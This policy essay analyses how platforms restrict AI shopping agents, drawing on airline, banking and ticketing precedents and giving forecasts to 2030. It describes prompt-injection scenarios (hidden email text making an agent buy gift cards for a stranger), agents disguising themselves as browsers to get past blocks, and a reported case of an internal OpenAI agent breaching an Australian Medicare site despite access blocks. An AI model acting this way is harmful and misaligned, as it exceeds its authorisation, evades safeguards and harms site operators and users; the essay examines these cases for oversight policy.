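For bank accounts, federal lawmakers started from the customer's wishes. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. Budgeting and payment apps often get this information through data aggregators such as Plaid, which connect apps with banks. An aggregator can log in as the customer with her bank password, much as Power Ventures did on Facebook. Banks are moving to OAuth, which UCP also uses, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) says the older method is still common.

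In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule implementing Section 1033. Banks would have to share a customer's transactions, balances and the details needed to start a payment with any company she authorised. They could not charge for sharing this data, as RegReport's *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024) explains. The largest banks would have to comply by April 2026 and the smallest by April 2030.

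The rule has not been repealed, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing it. The court found that the bureau had probably exceeded its authority. An appeal is on hold while the CFPB, under new leadership, rewrites the rule. By early August 2026 the bureau had sent a new version for White House review but had not published it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The new version was expected to let banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones. The court order binds only the CFPB, so state officials might try to enforce the existing rule.

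JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had already told aggregators in July 2025 that they would have to pay for data they had typically received free. An executive at the payments company Stripe called the charges "extortionate" in a letter to the CFPB, Banking Dive reported. Plaid agreed in September to pay, according to Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025). By November JPMorgan had new contracts with the aggregators responsible for more than 95% of data requests to its systems, and its spokesman said "the free market worked." Finovate, a financial-technology publication, says the bank settled for a lower and more predictable price than it had first proposed.

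JPMorgan now gets paid for data access it used to give away, customers kept their apps, and the aggregators negotiated the price down. But a legal right to share data has so far led to approved access under private contracts, much the same result as Ryanair's blocking.

Fees like these could affect shopping agents more than budgeting apps, because most price checks don't lead to a purchase. Suppose shops charged an agent five cents for each price check. Comparing 20 shops would cost $1, which is a lot to add to a $19 charger. If the agent checked all 20 every day for a month while it waited for a sale, the checks would cost $30.

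Congress is considering the GUARD Financial Data Act, which would let aggregators keep using customers' passwords if they explained the risks and offered an opt-out. Banks could not refuse them access to the accounts of customers who hadn't opted out, so a bank's own channel would have to compete with the password access it was meant to replace.

California made access depend on the restaurant's consent, while the CFPB tried to make it depend on the customer's. Both were protecting the side with less bargaining power: small restaurants against national apps, and customers against their banks. By that reasoning, Amazon looks more like the bank than the restaurant. But Section 1033 mainly covers access to information. A customer's Amazon order history is quite similar to a bank statement, whereas an order for a charger requires Amazon to sell and ship a product and handle any return.

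### One customer, any website

An AI agent usually buys one item for one person, and that customer probably buys no more than she would have without it. This weakens the case for keeping agents out. BoardFirst also served one passenger at a time and still lost in court, but each "A" boarding pass it obtained moved someone else back in the line.

Personal agents could cause the same problem at a limited release. Suppose 50,000 fans want 1,000 pairs of shoes, and 5,000 of them have agents that always check out faster than a person can. Those 5,000 fans get every pair, so each has a 20% chance and the other 45,000 have no chance. If everyone had such an agent, each fan's chance would be 2%. The BOTS Act's approach of punishing people who get around limits wouldn't help much, because nobody has exceeded the one-pair limit or used a false name. A prize draw would help, because each fan would have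 one entry with or without an agent.

An agent can also use almost any website without custom code, which makes individual permission less practical. A contract made sense for a travel agency that sold one airline's flights every day. An agent might visit a shop once to buy a washing machine part, and neither side would want to negotiate a contract for that. General rules, such as a file that lists what every agent may do, suit these visits better.

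This flexibility also weakens most platforms' bargaining position. Italian travel agencies could not easily replace Ryanair's flights, but most shops sell a tiny share of what an agent's users want, so the agent can go elsewhere if one blocks it. Amazon is one of the few shops whose absence users would notice quickly. But a faulty agent can make the same mistake at thousands of shops, while a faulty scraper made for one airline could cause trouble only there.

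### Passwords and hidden instructions

BoardFirst needed only a confirmation code for one flight. An agent in the user's browser may be able to act in any account she is logged in to, including her email and bank. This strengthens the case for restrictions, because one mistake can do much more damage.

An OAuth token would limit that damage, but the platform can refuse or cancel it. The platform can also count the requests made with the token, which makes it easier to charge for them. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* mentions concern about how often aggregators requested data, the same complaint eBay had about Bidder's Edge. A customer who wants to give her agent narrower access may therefore have to accept more control by the platform.

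Prompt injection has no close equivalent in the older cases. FareChase's scraper would have copied or skipped a sentence telling it to buy the most expensive ticket, but an AI agent might follow the instruction. Marketplaces are particularly exposed because outside sellers and customers write many of the product descriptions and reviews. This risk adds to Amazon's case for making agents identify themselves.

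The risk that text in reviews will trick an agent is a weaker reason to admit only agents with a contract. An approved agent that reads the same reviews can be tricked in the same way, and a contract between Amazon and the agent's maker won't protect the customer's email. A requirement to confirm risky actions would apply to agents with or without a contract. Shops also have an incentive to write text that steers agents towards more expensive products, so the platform can't be the only one checking for manipulation.

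### Rich agent makers and rival agents

Kate Bell ran BoardFirst from her kitchen and gave up within weeks of losing in the trial court. Perplexity could afford to appeal, and it won. Google, Meta and OpenAI have far more money than Perplexity, so a warning letter is unlikely to settle a dispute with any of them. This makes long lawsuits and appeals more likely than in the airline cases. It also makes deals between large companies more likely, though small developers may not get the same terms.

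Some of these companies have financial ties. In February 2026 Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that included a $50 billion investment by Amazon, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. That tie could help OpenAI's agents get into Amazon's store before other companies' agents. It doesn't seem to have done so yet, since TechSpot later reported that Amazon planned to block OpenAI's agents as well as Google's.

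Platforms also run agents that compete with the ones they block. Besides Buy for Me, Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus, which it expects to generate more than $10 billion in yearly sales. Amazon says shoppers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to finish a purchase, though those shoppers may already be closer to buying. Blocking Muse protects Rufus from a competitor, whatever Amazon's other reasons for doing it.

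This strengthens the case for oversight by competition authorities, and it is the least new of the differences, since American Airlines owned Sabre and Ryanair competed with the agencies it blocked. The Italian authority could fine Ryanair only after finding it dominant, and a similar case against a shop would probably also require proof of dominance. A small retailer that blocks every agent except its own would therefore face little risk from competition law.

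### Matching the past cases to agents' tasks

A single agent can resemble several of the past cases within a few minutes. It might compare prices for a charger, buy one through its user's account, and then try to buy 40 concert tickets through ten borrowed accounts. The table matches each past case to the task it most resembles.

| Past case | Agent task it resembles | What happened | Where the match is weak |
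|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder's Edge | Comparison | Injunction, then a settlement | It copied listings in bulk |
| FareChase | Comparison | Injunction; it dropped American's web fares | It supplied businesses, not individual travellers |
| PR Aviation | Comparison | EU court allowed contractual bans, subject to national law | It copied data for a public website |
| Airline-owned reservation systems | Comparison by a platform's own agent | Federal rules against biased ranking, until 2004 | They served travel agents |
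| Skiplagged | Comparison and personal errands | $9.4 million award over a logo | It specialised in hidden-city tickets |
| BoardFirst | Personal errands | Permanent ban from Southwest's site | "A" passes were scarce |
| Power Ventures | Personal errands | Facebook won under the CFAA | Its own servers entered accounts, as Muse's do |
| Kiwi.com and Ryanair's unlicensed agencies | Personal errands | A ban for Kiwi.com at Southwest; contracts with Ryanair | They resold tickets and often withheld customers' contact details |
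| Food-delivery apps | Personal errands | California required the restaurant's consent | They advertised restaurants and sent their own drivers |
| Bank-data aggregators | Personal errands | Paid contracts, while the free-access rule went unenforced | They mostly read data |
| Ticket brokers | Bulk buying of scarce goods | BOTS Act, with few penalties | Many relied on hired people |
| Sneaker bots | Bulk buying of scarce goods | Prize draws, cancelled orders and more supply | They relied on speed and many accounts |

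## How are platforms likely to constrain AI agents by 2030?

The older disputes suggest a rough sequence. A platform tolerates an intermediary for a while, then blocks it, then sues it. Eventually the two sides sign a contract for approved access, mostly on the platform's terms, and a competition authority investigates how the platform obtained those terms. Ryanair's fight with online travel agencies is the only dispute that went through all five stages, though not in that order, because Ryanair sued Booking.com three years before it released its stronger version of Shield.

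### How often did disputes follow this sequence?

Twelve earlier disputes have gone on long enough to show how they turned out.

| Result | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The intermediary lost its access | Bidder's Edge, FareChase, BoardFirst, Kiwi.com at Southwest, Power Ventures, hiQ |
| Approved access | Ryanair's agencies, bank-data aggregators, food-delivery apps |
| The intermediary carried on without permission | Skiplagged, ticket brokers, sneaker bots |

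Nine of the twelve fights reached court, counting Ticketmaster's suit against the toolmaker RMG as part of the fight with ticket brokers. Only Ryanair's ended in approved access, mostly because of Shield, its bot-blocking software. Financial data aggregators signed contracts after JPMorgan demanded fees. Delivery apps needed restaurants' consent because California and the FTC required it. Lawsuits have mostly removed intermediaries, so the step from lawsuit to contract is the weakest in the sequence.

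Approved access accounts for three of the twelve disputes (25%), or six of fifteen (40%) if Ryanair's deals with Kiwi.com, Expedia, Lastminute and Booking.com count separately. The true share is probably higher, because these counts leave out deals that nobody fought over in public.

Size seems to matter more than the order of events. Most of the intermediaries that lost access were small, like Bidder's Edge and BoardFirst. Those that got contracts, such as Ryanair's agencies, already handled a lot of the platform's business. Google, Meta and OpenAI are more like the intermediaries that got contracts, while a developer working alone is more like those that lost access.

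Amazon has moved through the early stages much faster than the airlines did.

| Stage | Earlier disputes | Amazon and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Over seven years for Kiwi.com at Southwest, about seven for Skiplagged | About two weeks for Comet, under three for Muse |
| From blocking to a contract | A few months for Ryanair's first partners, 21 months for Booking.com | No contract after 15 months with Comet or two with Muse |
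| Lawsuit | About 10 months for Kiwi.com, five years for Ryanair and Booking.com | 13 months so far against Perplexity |
| Competition authority | 32 months from Ryanair's wider identity check to the Italian fine | Not reached |

### Eight forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements based on only twelve past disputes. Three of those (25%) ended in approved access, and a thirteenth with the same outcome would raise the share to 31%. None involved an intermediary as rich as Meta or Google. A ten-point gap between two forecasts means little. Each deadline is December 31 of the year given.

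| Deadline | Test | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Amazon or an AI company confirms a signed agreement that lets the company's agent place orders in Amazon's US store | 65% |
| 2028 | In a contested case, a US court grants an injunction or damages against an AI agent's maker or user for breaking a site's terms or causing someone else to | 60% |
| 2028 | The published terms of at least five of the ten largest US online retailers require AI agents to identify themselves | 75% |
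| 2029 | A filing, price list or confirmed news report shows an AI company paying a large shop, airline or ticket seller for its agent's access | 40% |
| 2028 | Ticketmaster, AXS, SeatGeek, Nike or Adidas publishes a limit on AI agents in limited releases that doesn't apply to its ordinary sales | 75% |
| 2029 | A competition authority in the US, the UK or the EU opens a formal case over a shop, airline or ticket seller that blocks outside agents | 55% |
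| 2029 | Congress, a US state, the UK or the EU enacts a law that expressly lets such platforms refuse AI agents, or lets users bring them | 35% |
| 2029 | At least ten of the twenty largest US online retailers take orders from any agent that identifies itself, without a separate contract with its maker | 30% |

### Will Amazon sign with a rival?

All three disputes that ended in approved access involved intermediaries with a lot of business, which would suggest a probability well above 65%. But Amazon can wait, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has been talking about deals for over a year without announcing one. In October 2025 he told analysts that the two sides needed the right "exchange of value". Modern Retail (2025) called this the first clear sign that Amazon was open to outside shopping agents, and quoted an analyst who thought Amazon's direction was still an open question. In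 February 2026 Jassy was still asking for a "value exchange that makes sense for both parties", according to Retail Brew's *Amazon CEO says shoppers will choose retailers over third party AI platforms* (2026).

Jassy's most recent remarks are a little warmer. On November 17, 2026, he said Amazon had never ruled out opening its store to outside agents and was talking to each of the companies involved, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026). The article names Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct's agent. Jassy also said he expected people to shop mainly through agents that work with the retailers they already like. A deal might therefore have Muse pass the order to Amazon's own agent, which would count as long as the customer could finish the purchase from inside Muse.

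Amazon has already let outside AI into other parts of its business. In September 2026 it launched a plugin that lets sellers use its Seller Assistant from Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*, 2026). That month it also began helping advertisers reach people in ChatGPT (MediaPost, *Amazon Lets Advertisers Into ChatGPT Through OpenAI Partnership*, 2026). Neither arrangement would meet the test. Both help the sellers and advertisers who pay Amazon, while a shopping agent could reduce what they spend on ads.

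OpenAI seems the most likely first partner because Amazon has invested in it. If Amazon publishes conditions under which any agent maker can apply, the probability of a deal should rise to about 85%. If Amazon has made no deal by the end of 2027 and outside agents still account for few sales elsewhere, 45% would be more reasonable.

### Terms of service and agent identification

Southwest won contract claims against BoardFirst and Kiwi.com, and LinkedIn won one against hiQ. American lost its contract claim against Skiplagged because it sued too late, and Meta lost to Bright Data because of how its own terms were worded. Platforms can avoid both mistakes, and the law firm Ballard Spahr is already telling retailers how. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises them to prohibit automated agents explicitly and to keep records of warning letters, technical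 blocks and evasion. The next retailer to sue should therefore have better evidence than Amazon had.

That would justify a probability above 60% if there were more time. Large defendants can appeal or settle, and proving harm from one customer's purchase is hard. Nearly all of the probability is for a ruling against an agent maker. A ruling against an ordinary user has perhaps a 5% chance, since a shop can suspend a customer's account without suing her. The main development to watch is the district court's decision on Amazon's amended complaint. If the judge dismisses the contract claim because the customer was the one using the site, the probability should fall to about 40%.

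Requiring agents to identify themselves is cheaper than suing, and almost every platform wants it. Amazon's terms already require it, and IT之家 reports that Home Depot's chief information officer would welcome agents that identify themselves before they start shopping. Ryanair went further by checking the passengers behind agencies' bookings. Growing agent traffic may lead other shops to require identification too. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic. Cheq has a commercial interest in that figure, and the increase presumably started from a low base.

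The test covers only what retailers write in their terms. Agents may not comply, since few of them are easy to verify today. Compliance should improve if identified agents get through checkout more reliably than disguised ones, but the rules will have little effect if shops continue to refuse identified agents more often.

### Fees and scarce goods

JPMorgan's contracts with data aggregators are the best precedent for charging agents for access. X also sells access to its data, and Lufthansa added a surcharge to bookings through reservation systems. But airlines have often paid reservation systems, and hotels have often paid travel agencies. Jassy's phrase "value exchange" leaves open who would pay whom, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said only that Meta will agree terms that make sense for the companies it works with.

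The estimate is also lower because payments may stay secret. Ryanair never disclosed the terms of its settlement with Expedia, and an AI company might secretly pay a shop for years. Ordinary advertising and investments don't count towards the test. A published charge for each price check would be an early sign that fees are coming. If large shops start paying OpenAI or Meta a commission on sales, 25% would be a better estimate.

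Sellers of scarce tickets and shoes are likely to set special limits on agents for limited releases, because they have tried nearly everything else. Purchase limits won't stop personal agents from beating people to the checkout. A seller could ban agents for the first hour or make everyone enter a draw in person. The probability isn't higher mainly because some sellers may ban agents from all their sales, which wouldn't count as a special limit for limited releases. One popular sale in which fans with agents visibly got most of the tickets would probably lead sellers to adopt such limits.

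### Competition authorities and legislatures

Only one of the twelve disputes led to a competition case over blocking, so the starting estimate is about 8%. The final estimate is much higher because Amazon has a stronger market position than most of the earlier platforms and runs its own shopping agents. The Italian authority's reasoning about Ryanair and comparison sites would apply fairly easily to Amazon and shopping agents. Meta and OpenAI can also afford to file a well-documented complaint.

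Opening a case is much easier than winning one, and the Italian authority was slow to reach a decision, so the chance that any authority finds a violation by the end of 2029 is about 15%. Signing a few contracts wouldn't necessarily protect Amazon, because the Italian case was partly about the restrictive terms in Ryanair's agreements. If Amazon refused one agent maker but admitted its competitor, a formal complaint from the refused company would raise the chance that an authority opens a case to about 75%.

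Legislatures have both restricted and protected outside access to businesses' services and data. California required delivery apps to get restaurants' consent, while federal law gave bank customers a right to their data. Congress banned ticket bots but has repeatedly let bills on shopping bots die. The estimate is only 35%, even though fifty states, Britain and the EU could all act, because the test requires an express rule on shops, airlines or ticket sellers, and most AI bills are about something else.

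A law giving platforms a veto over AI agents and a law giving users a right to use them are about equally likely. A veto would be easiest to pass for small shops, whose complaints about Amazon's Buy for Me resemble those of the restaurants. Such a law could restrict Amazon's agent more than Meta's. If a bill passed one chamber in California, it would change these odds by ten or fifteen percentage points.

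### Open access or partner networks?

The boldest case for open access comes from the research firm Forrester, whose *As Consumers Turn To Agentic AI Use Cases, Businesses Must Adapt* predicts that consumers will reject shopping agents built by individual businesses because a personal agent knows far more about its user. If that is right, a shop that blocks personal agents is mostly turning away its own customers. Emily Pfeiffer warned on Forrester's *Commerce technology* blog in October 2026 that a retailer that blocks all agents can block shoppers too.

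Retail TouchPoints' *Agentic Commerce* takes the opposite view, arguing that no brand with market power would willingly become a "shipping utility". It argues that agents mainly suit small sellers, who gain more from being found than they lose from weaker customer relationships, and cites Walmart and Amazon as companies that blocked outside agents. PYMNTS's *What Happens to Stores When AI Agents Do the Shopping?* compares Amazon and eBay's strategy to owning both the bridge and the toll booth.

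Walmart has since changed sides and, like Best Buy and Shopify, is now a partner of Meta's Muse, according to Herrera (2026) in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. *Forrester研报：GenZ将引领2027 AI代理购物革命* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that Walmart has opened an "Agent Gateway" through which outside agents can buy for their users. This counts against the prediction that big retailers would hold out, but it isn't open access, because a company that runs a gateway can still decide which agents can use it.

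Large retailers will most likely admit some outside agents but not all. There is about an 85% chance that at least ten of the twenty largest US online retailers will let some outside agents complete purchases by the end of 2029, but only a 30% chance that they will let in any agent that identifies itself. The second figure is lower because platforms have usually kept control through contracts, which large AI companies can get. Small developers would suffer most if access depended on contracts. UCP doesn't require them, so the 30% estimate should rise if Google moves the standard beyond pilot merchants and large retailers don't add their own conditions.

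How hard either side bargains will depend on how many people shop through agents, and published forecasts differ widely. Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) estimated that agents could account for 15% to 25% of US online retail sales by 2030. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects nearly $300 billion, or about 15%, up from around 3% in 2026. The 中财网 article gives a figure of $1 trillion for US consumer retail in 2030. These forecasts probably count different things, since some may include purchases that began with a question to a chatbot and others only those that an agent completed.

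Recent evidence favours the lower end. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* puts sales driven by AI platforms at $19.74 billion for the year, about 4% below its December 2025 projection, and expects slower growth from 2027 than previously forecast. Silberstein (2026), in *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027*, reports a study finding that only a small portion of consumers will soon be comfortable giving an agent full purchasing power. State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* applied a stricter test, whether any major retailer attributed more than 5% of its online sales to agentic checkout, and found none that did.

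Slow adoption would delay contracts and competition cases more than identification rules, which a shop can write easily. It is also the least certain of these assumptions, because agents have been improving quickly and people could become more willing to use them. If any large retailer passes the 5% mark before 2028, an Amazon deal, fees and a competition case all become more likely.

### Which platforms can hold out?

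A platform can refuse agents for a long time if its customers come to it anyway. Amazon is the clearest example. It takes 40% of US online retail spending, and 90% of its shoppers start their searches on its own site, according to Modern Retail (2026). Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that more than 400 million customers had used the company's own agent, Alexa for Shopping, in the past year.

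Blocking Muse costs Amazon almost nothing for now. Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had set up Muse, more than a quarter of them shopped with it, and the average purchase was over $200. If 2.5 million people each made one such purchase, they would spend $500 million. EMARKETER's figures imply total US online sales of roughly $1.6 trillion a year, so Amazon's 40% share would be about $650 billion. Even if all of those Muse purchases would otherwise have gone to Amazon, it would have lost less than 0.1% of its annual US online sales.

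By 2030 the same decision could be expensive. The EMARKETER projection implies a market of about $2 trillion, and Amazon's current share of that would be $800 billion. If agents handled 15% of Amazon's sales, $120 billion would depend on whether they could use its store. Amazon wouldn't lose all of it, because its own agent would make some of the purchases and many customers would open Amazon themselves. But with that much at risk, Amazon would have a reason to settle earlier. One sign of this would be Jassy telling investors that outside agents had hurt Amazon's advertising, which he denied in October.

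Sellers of goods with no close substitute can also keep blocking agents, at least for those goods. A fan who wants to see Taylor Swift won't settle for a different singer just because the ticket site blocks the fan's AI agent. Nike has the same advantage with rare Jordans but not with ordinary running shoes. Ryanair has it on routes that no other airline flies.

Most shops have no such protection. If Best Buy refused an agent, the agent could usually find the same television at Walmart, so it makes sense that both became Muse partners. Small shops have even less power to refuse large agents, although they may need agents less if they have loyal customers.

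United falls in between. It has little competition on some routes from its hubs and plenty on others, and its November ban on AI agents covers all of them. American tried to push travel agencies into its preferred channels, but lost bookings forced it to retreat after about 13 months. United will lose fewer bookings to its ban while few travellers use agents to book. If business travellers start using them in large numbers, United will probably replace the ban with a list of approved agents well before 2030.

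## What would these constraints do for the oversight of AI agents?

If United replaces its ban with a list of approved agents, it will know whose software is buying its tickets and can drop an agent that keeps booking the wrong flights. Both are part of oversight, which means being able to find out which agent acted, for whom and under what limits, to stop it, and to hold someone responsible. Any benefit to oversight is a by-product, because airlines and shops developed access control mainly to protect their sales and servers.

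### What can a shop see and stop?

If a customer asks her agent for 4 chargers and it orders 40, the shop can tell whom the agent was acting for, because it has her account, card and address. But it can't tell who made the agent unless the agent identifies itself, and many don't. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI, and six openly used browser-like user-agent strings and home or local internet addresses. A shop that takes orders only from identified agents gives makers a direct reason to have their agents identify themselves.

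The shop knows less about the agent's limits. A signed payment mandate can prove that the customer allowed a certain budget, and an order for 40 chargers may fit within it. But only the customer and the agent's provider can see the instruction to buy 4, so the order would look correct in the shop's records.

Once somebody notices the mistake, the shop can cancel the order and withdraw the agent's access. This helps because the customer may have no good way to stop the agent herself. Only 20 of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented way to pause or stop them, and users of Comet and Browser Use could not easily step in before the agent had finished. But a shop can block the agent only from its own store, and the agent could order another 40 chargers from the next one. Stopping an agent halfway can also do harm, for example if an airline blocks it after it has cancelled the old flight but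 before it has booked the new one.

A large platform's main advantage in overseeing agents is that it serves so many customers. If an update made an agent misread quantities, 3,000 people might each receive one strange parcel and assume the mistake was theirs. Amazon would see 3,000 odd orders from the same agent, followed by a wave of returns. It could pause the agent within hours, and would want to because it would have to handle the returns. This is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, because Amazon couldn't easily connect the orders if each seemed to come from a person using Chrome.

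### What shops have no reason to check

Companies can turn away an agent even if it is safe. United's ban applies to careful and careless agents alike, and Amazon's chief executive has talked about deals in terms of a "value exchange". Amazon might refuse a reliable agent because it skips the ads, or admit a worse one because its maker pays. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, so it would be judging competitors.

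Agent makers often can't find out why a site refused them, so even those that want to behave well don't know what to change. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* looked at refusals of programs that fetch pages for AI users and found that 88% came from sites whose robots.txt files didn't ban those programs.

Two companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, served 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. This concentration could help in an emergency, because either company could cut off a faulty agent at thousands of sites at once. But a mistaken rule would affect just as many sites, and neither company has any public duty to hear an agent maker's appeal.

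A site also sees only its own part of an agent's task. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email causes an agent to buy gift cards and send the codes to a stranger. The email service sees the agent open a message, the shop sees a customer buy gift cards, and the bank sees an ordinary payment. The agent's provider is much more likely to have a record of the whole sequence.

The company that supplies the model may also see a lot of what an agent does, and there are few such companies. Almost all the agents in the Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But responsibility is still often split. HubSpot, for instance, lets businesses set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and its customers can't inspect how the model works.

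### Does it pay an agent to identify itself?

The measurements in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* can be used to roughly estimate how much it costs a maker to have its agent tell sites that it is an agent. Suppose the maker earns $1 for each successful errand and sends the agent to 100 sites, all of which would serve an ordinary browser. If the agent passes for a browser, it succeeds on all 100 sites and the maker earns $100.

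In October 2026, about 18% of sites refused a test program that used the name of Anthropic's page fetcher, Claude-User, without proof that it was the real one. An agent refused at that rate would earn $82. Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes, got 77% of the pages the test program couldn't get and 95% of those it could. At those rates it would earn about $92.

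A maker that cares only about money will declare its agent if the expected penalty for hiding it is at least as large as the extra money the maker would earn by doing so.

| Situation | Hidden agent earns | Declared agent earns | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites can't verify the agent's name | $100 | $82 | $18 |
| Sites can verify it | $100 | $92 | $8 |
| Sites can verify it, and fraud checks stop 10 purchases by the hidden agent | $90 | $92 | None |

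If a hidden agent has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the actual penalty would have to be $360 per 100 errands in the first row and $160 in the second. In the third row, declaring is more profitable even without a penalty, because shops accept payments from agents they recognise and block some purchases they can't explain. The ten blocked purchases are an assumption. The other figures come from tests that fetched pages without buying anything, so losses on real purchases could be larger or smaller.

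Some of the refusals in the first row are reasonable. A site can't tell whether a program calling itself Claude-User really is Anthropic's, and sites have long blocked programs that falsely claim to be Google's crawler. Sites blocked Anthropic's real fetcher on only 2% of the pages that had refused the test program. The fetcher did not open another 14% because it follows robots.txt rules or other opt-outs, which a hidden agent can ignore.

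The burden therefore falls mostly on small developers and researchers, who have no published addresses that sites recognise. Signed requests would let them prove who they are, but a site could still refuse developers it had never heard of. At present, though, sites refuse bots with unfamiliar names less often than those with famous ones. Only 5.7% of sites refused a test program that called itself an unknown research bot, so a developer can get fairly good access by admitting that its program is a bot while revealing almost nothing about who made it.

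No single site can fix these incentives. A shop that refuses declared agents gets rid of some unwanted visitors and suffers only a small part of the harm when makers respond by hiding their agents on every site. Sites would be better off collectively if they all treated declared agents at least as well as hidden ones, but each gains by letting the others go first. A common standard could help, and so could Cloudflare and Akamai, whose default settings affect many sites.

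### Identifying a single errand

Even a verified signature usually identifies only the agent's provider. If one Muse user's agent causes problems, a shop with no other information may have to block every Muse user.

Alan Chan and colleagues made a more precise proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which would give each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up its safety certifications, for example, or whom to contact to shut it down. The shop with the order for 40 chargers could then ask the provider to stop that one agent and leave the others running.

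*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) extended the idea to shared systems outside the agents. These would link an agent's actions to a user or company, let people report incidents, and sometimes reverse what an agent had done. Shops already offer a simple form of reversal in refunds, but a leaked password or a missed flight is much harder to undo.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agents.txt, with separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents, crawlers that collect training data and malicious bots. In its example, a personal agent may read up to 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day without logging in, while a subscriber's agent gets unlimited access if it presents a credential showing that it acts for the subscriber. Honest makers of agents would know from such a file what a site expects of them.

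The server would choose which rule to apply based on what the agent declares about itself, including its purpose. A crawler collecting training data would get easier terms by calling itself a personal agent, and a malicious bot would not declare itself malicious. A site can use a signature to verify an agent's name but not its purpose, so it would have to watch what the agent does or rely on someone to punish false declarations later.

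### What the Medicare breach tests

An incident in Australia gives some idea of what a site can catch by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to a Medicare statistics site run by another agency, Services Australia.

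There the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or credentials.

The Institute's defences seem to have worked, but Services Australia could not learn from an attempt on another organisation's site. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks on the Medicare site. An alarm alerting a person to those blocks might have exposed the agent in June. Instead, the agency heard about the breach from OpenAI.

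| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the Medicare site | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the breach internally | By August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw | September 15 | 88 |

The access controls that shops use would have helped little here, and fixing the flaw in the reporting page would have helped much more. Requiring agents to identify themselves at login or checkout would not have affected this agent, because it used neither. It wasn't a product, so it would not have appeared on any list of approved agents. If OpenAI had signed its internal agents' requests, the agency's logs would have shown whose agent it was, but only to someone who already had a reason to look.

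The prime minister's department's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* similarly says that developers can see the most about what their models do. OpenAI had the evidence from the first day, but found it only through a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took about another month to tell the agency, using an email address meant for tips from the public. The department's review called the timing and method of this disclosure inadequate. It recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

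On October 2, OpenAI again reported its own breach, disclosing that it had hacked another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The Medicare case doesn't show that platforms can't usefully oversee ordinary errands, because a break-in through a software flaw is much harder to catch than a mistaken shopping order. A shop can check a customer's account, a payment and a parcel, none of which the Medicare site had. But approved-agent lists cover only agents that apply for access, and the most dangerous agents may be the ones that never apply.

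### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the customer may be responsible for what her agent does on Amazon. That seems fair if she tells the agent to use ten false names to get around a ticket limit. It seems much less fair if she asks for 4 chargers and the agent breaks into a restricted part of the site while looking for them. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and she didn't intend the agent to go there. If the court's reasoning also meant that the agent's maker hadn't accessed the site, there might be no one liable under hacking law.

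Customers can usually do little to prevent such mistakes. They can't repair the software, and 12 of the 30 agents in the Index offered users no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a limit.

Suppose a fault in an AI agent affects one order in 1,000 and costs the customer $50 each time, and the agent's maker could fix it for $10,000. Over a million orders the fault costs customers $50,000, so the fix is worth paying for. But the expected loss on any one order is only 5 cents, so few customers would look into it or change agents. The maker saves $10,000 by leaving the fault alone if customers bear the losses, but saves $40,000 by fixing it if the maker has to bear them.

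A sensible rule would hold the user responsible for what she asked the agent to do and the provider responsible when the agent departs from her instructions. Courts could still reach this result through contract or other claims, but they would need the shop's log of what the agent did and the provider's record of what the user told it. A provider that kept no such record would have trouble showing that the user was at fault.

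The Medicare case is simpler because there was no customer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breaches happened during the company's own training and evaluation. OpenAI both built and ran the agent, so it would be responsible even under a rule that put the blame on the user. The company apologised publicly, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

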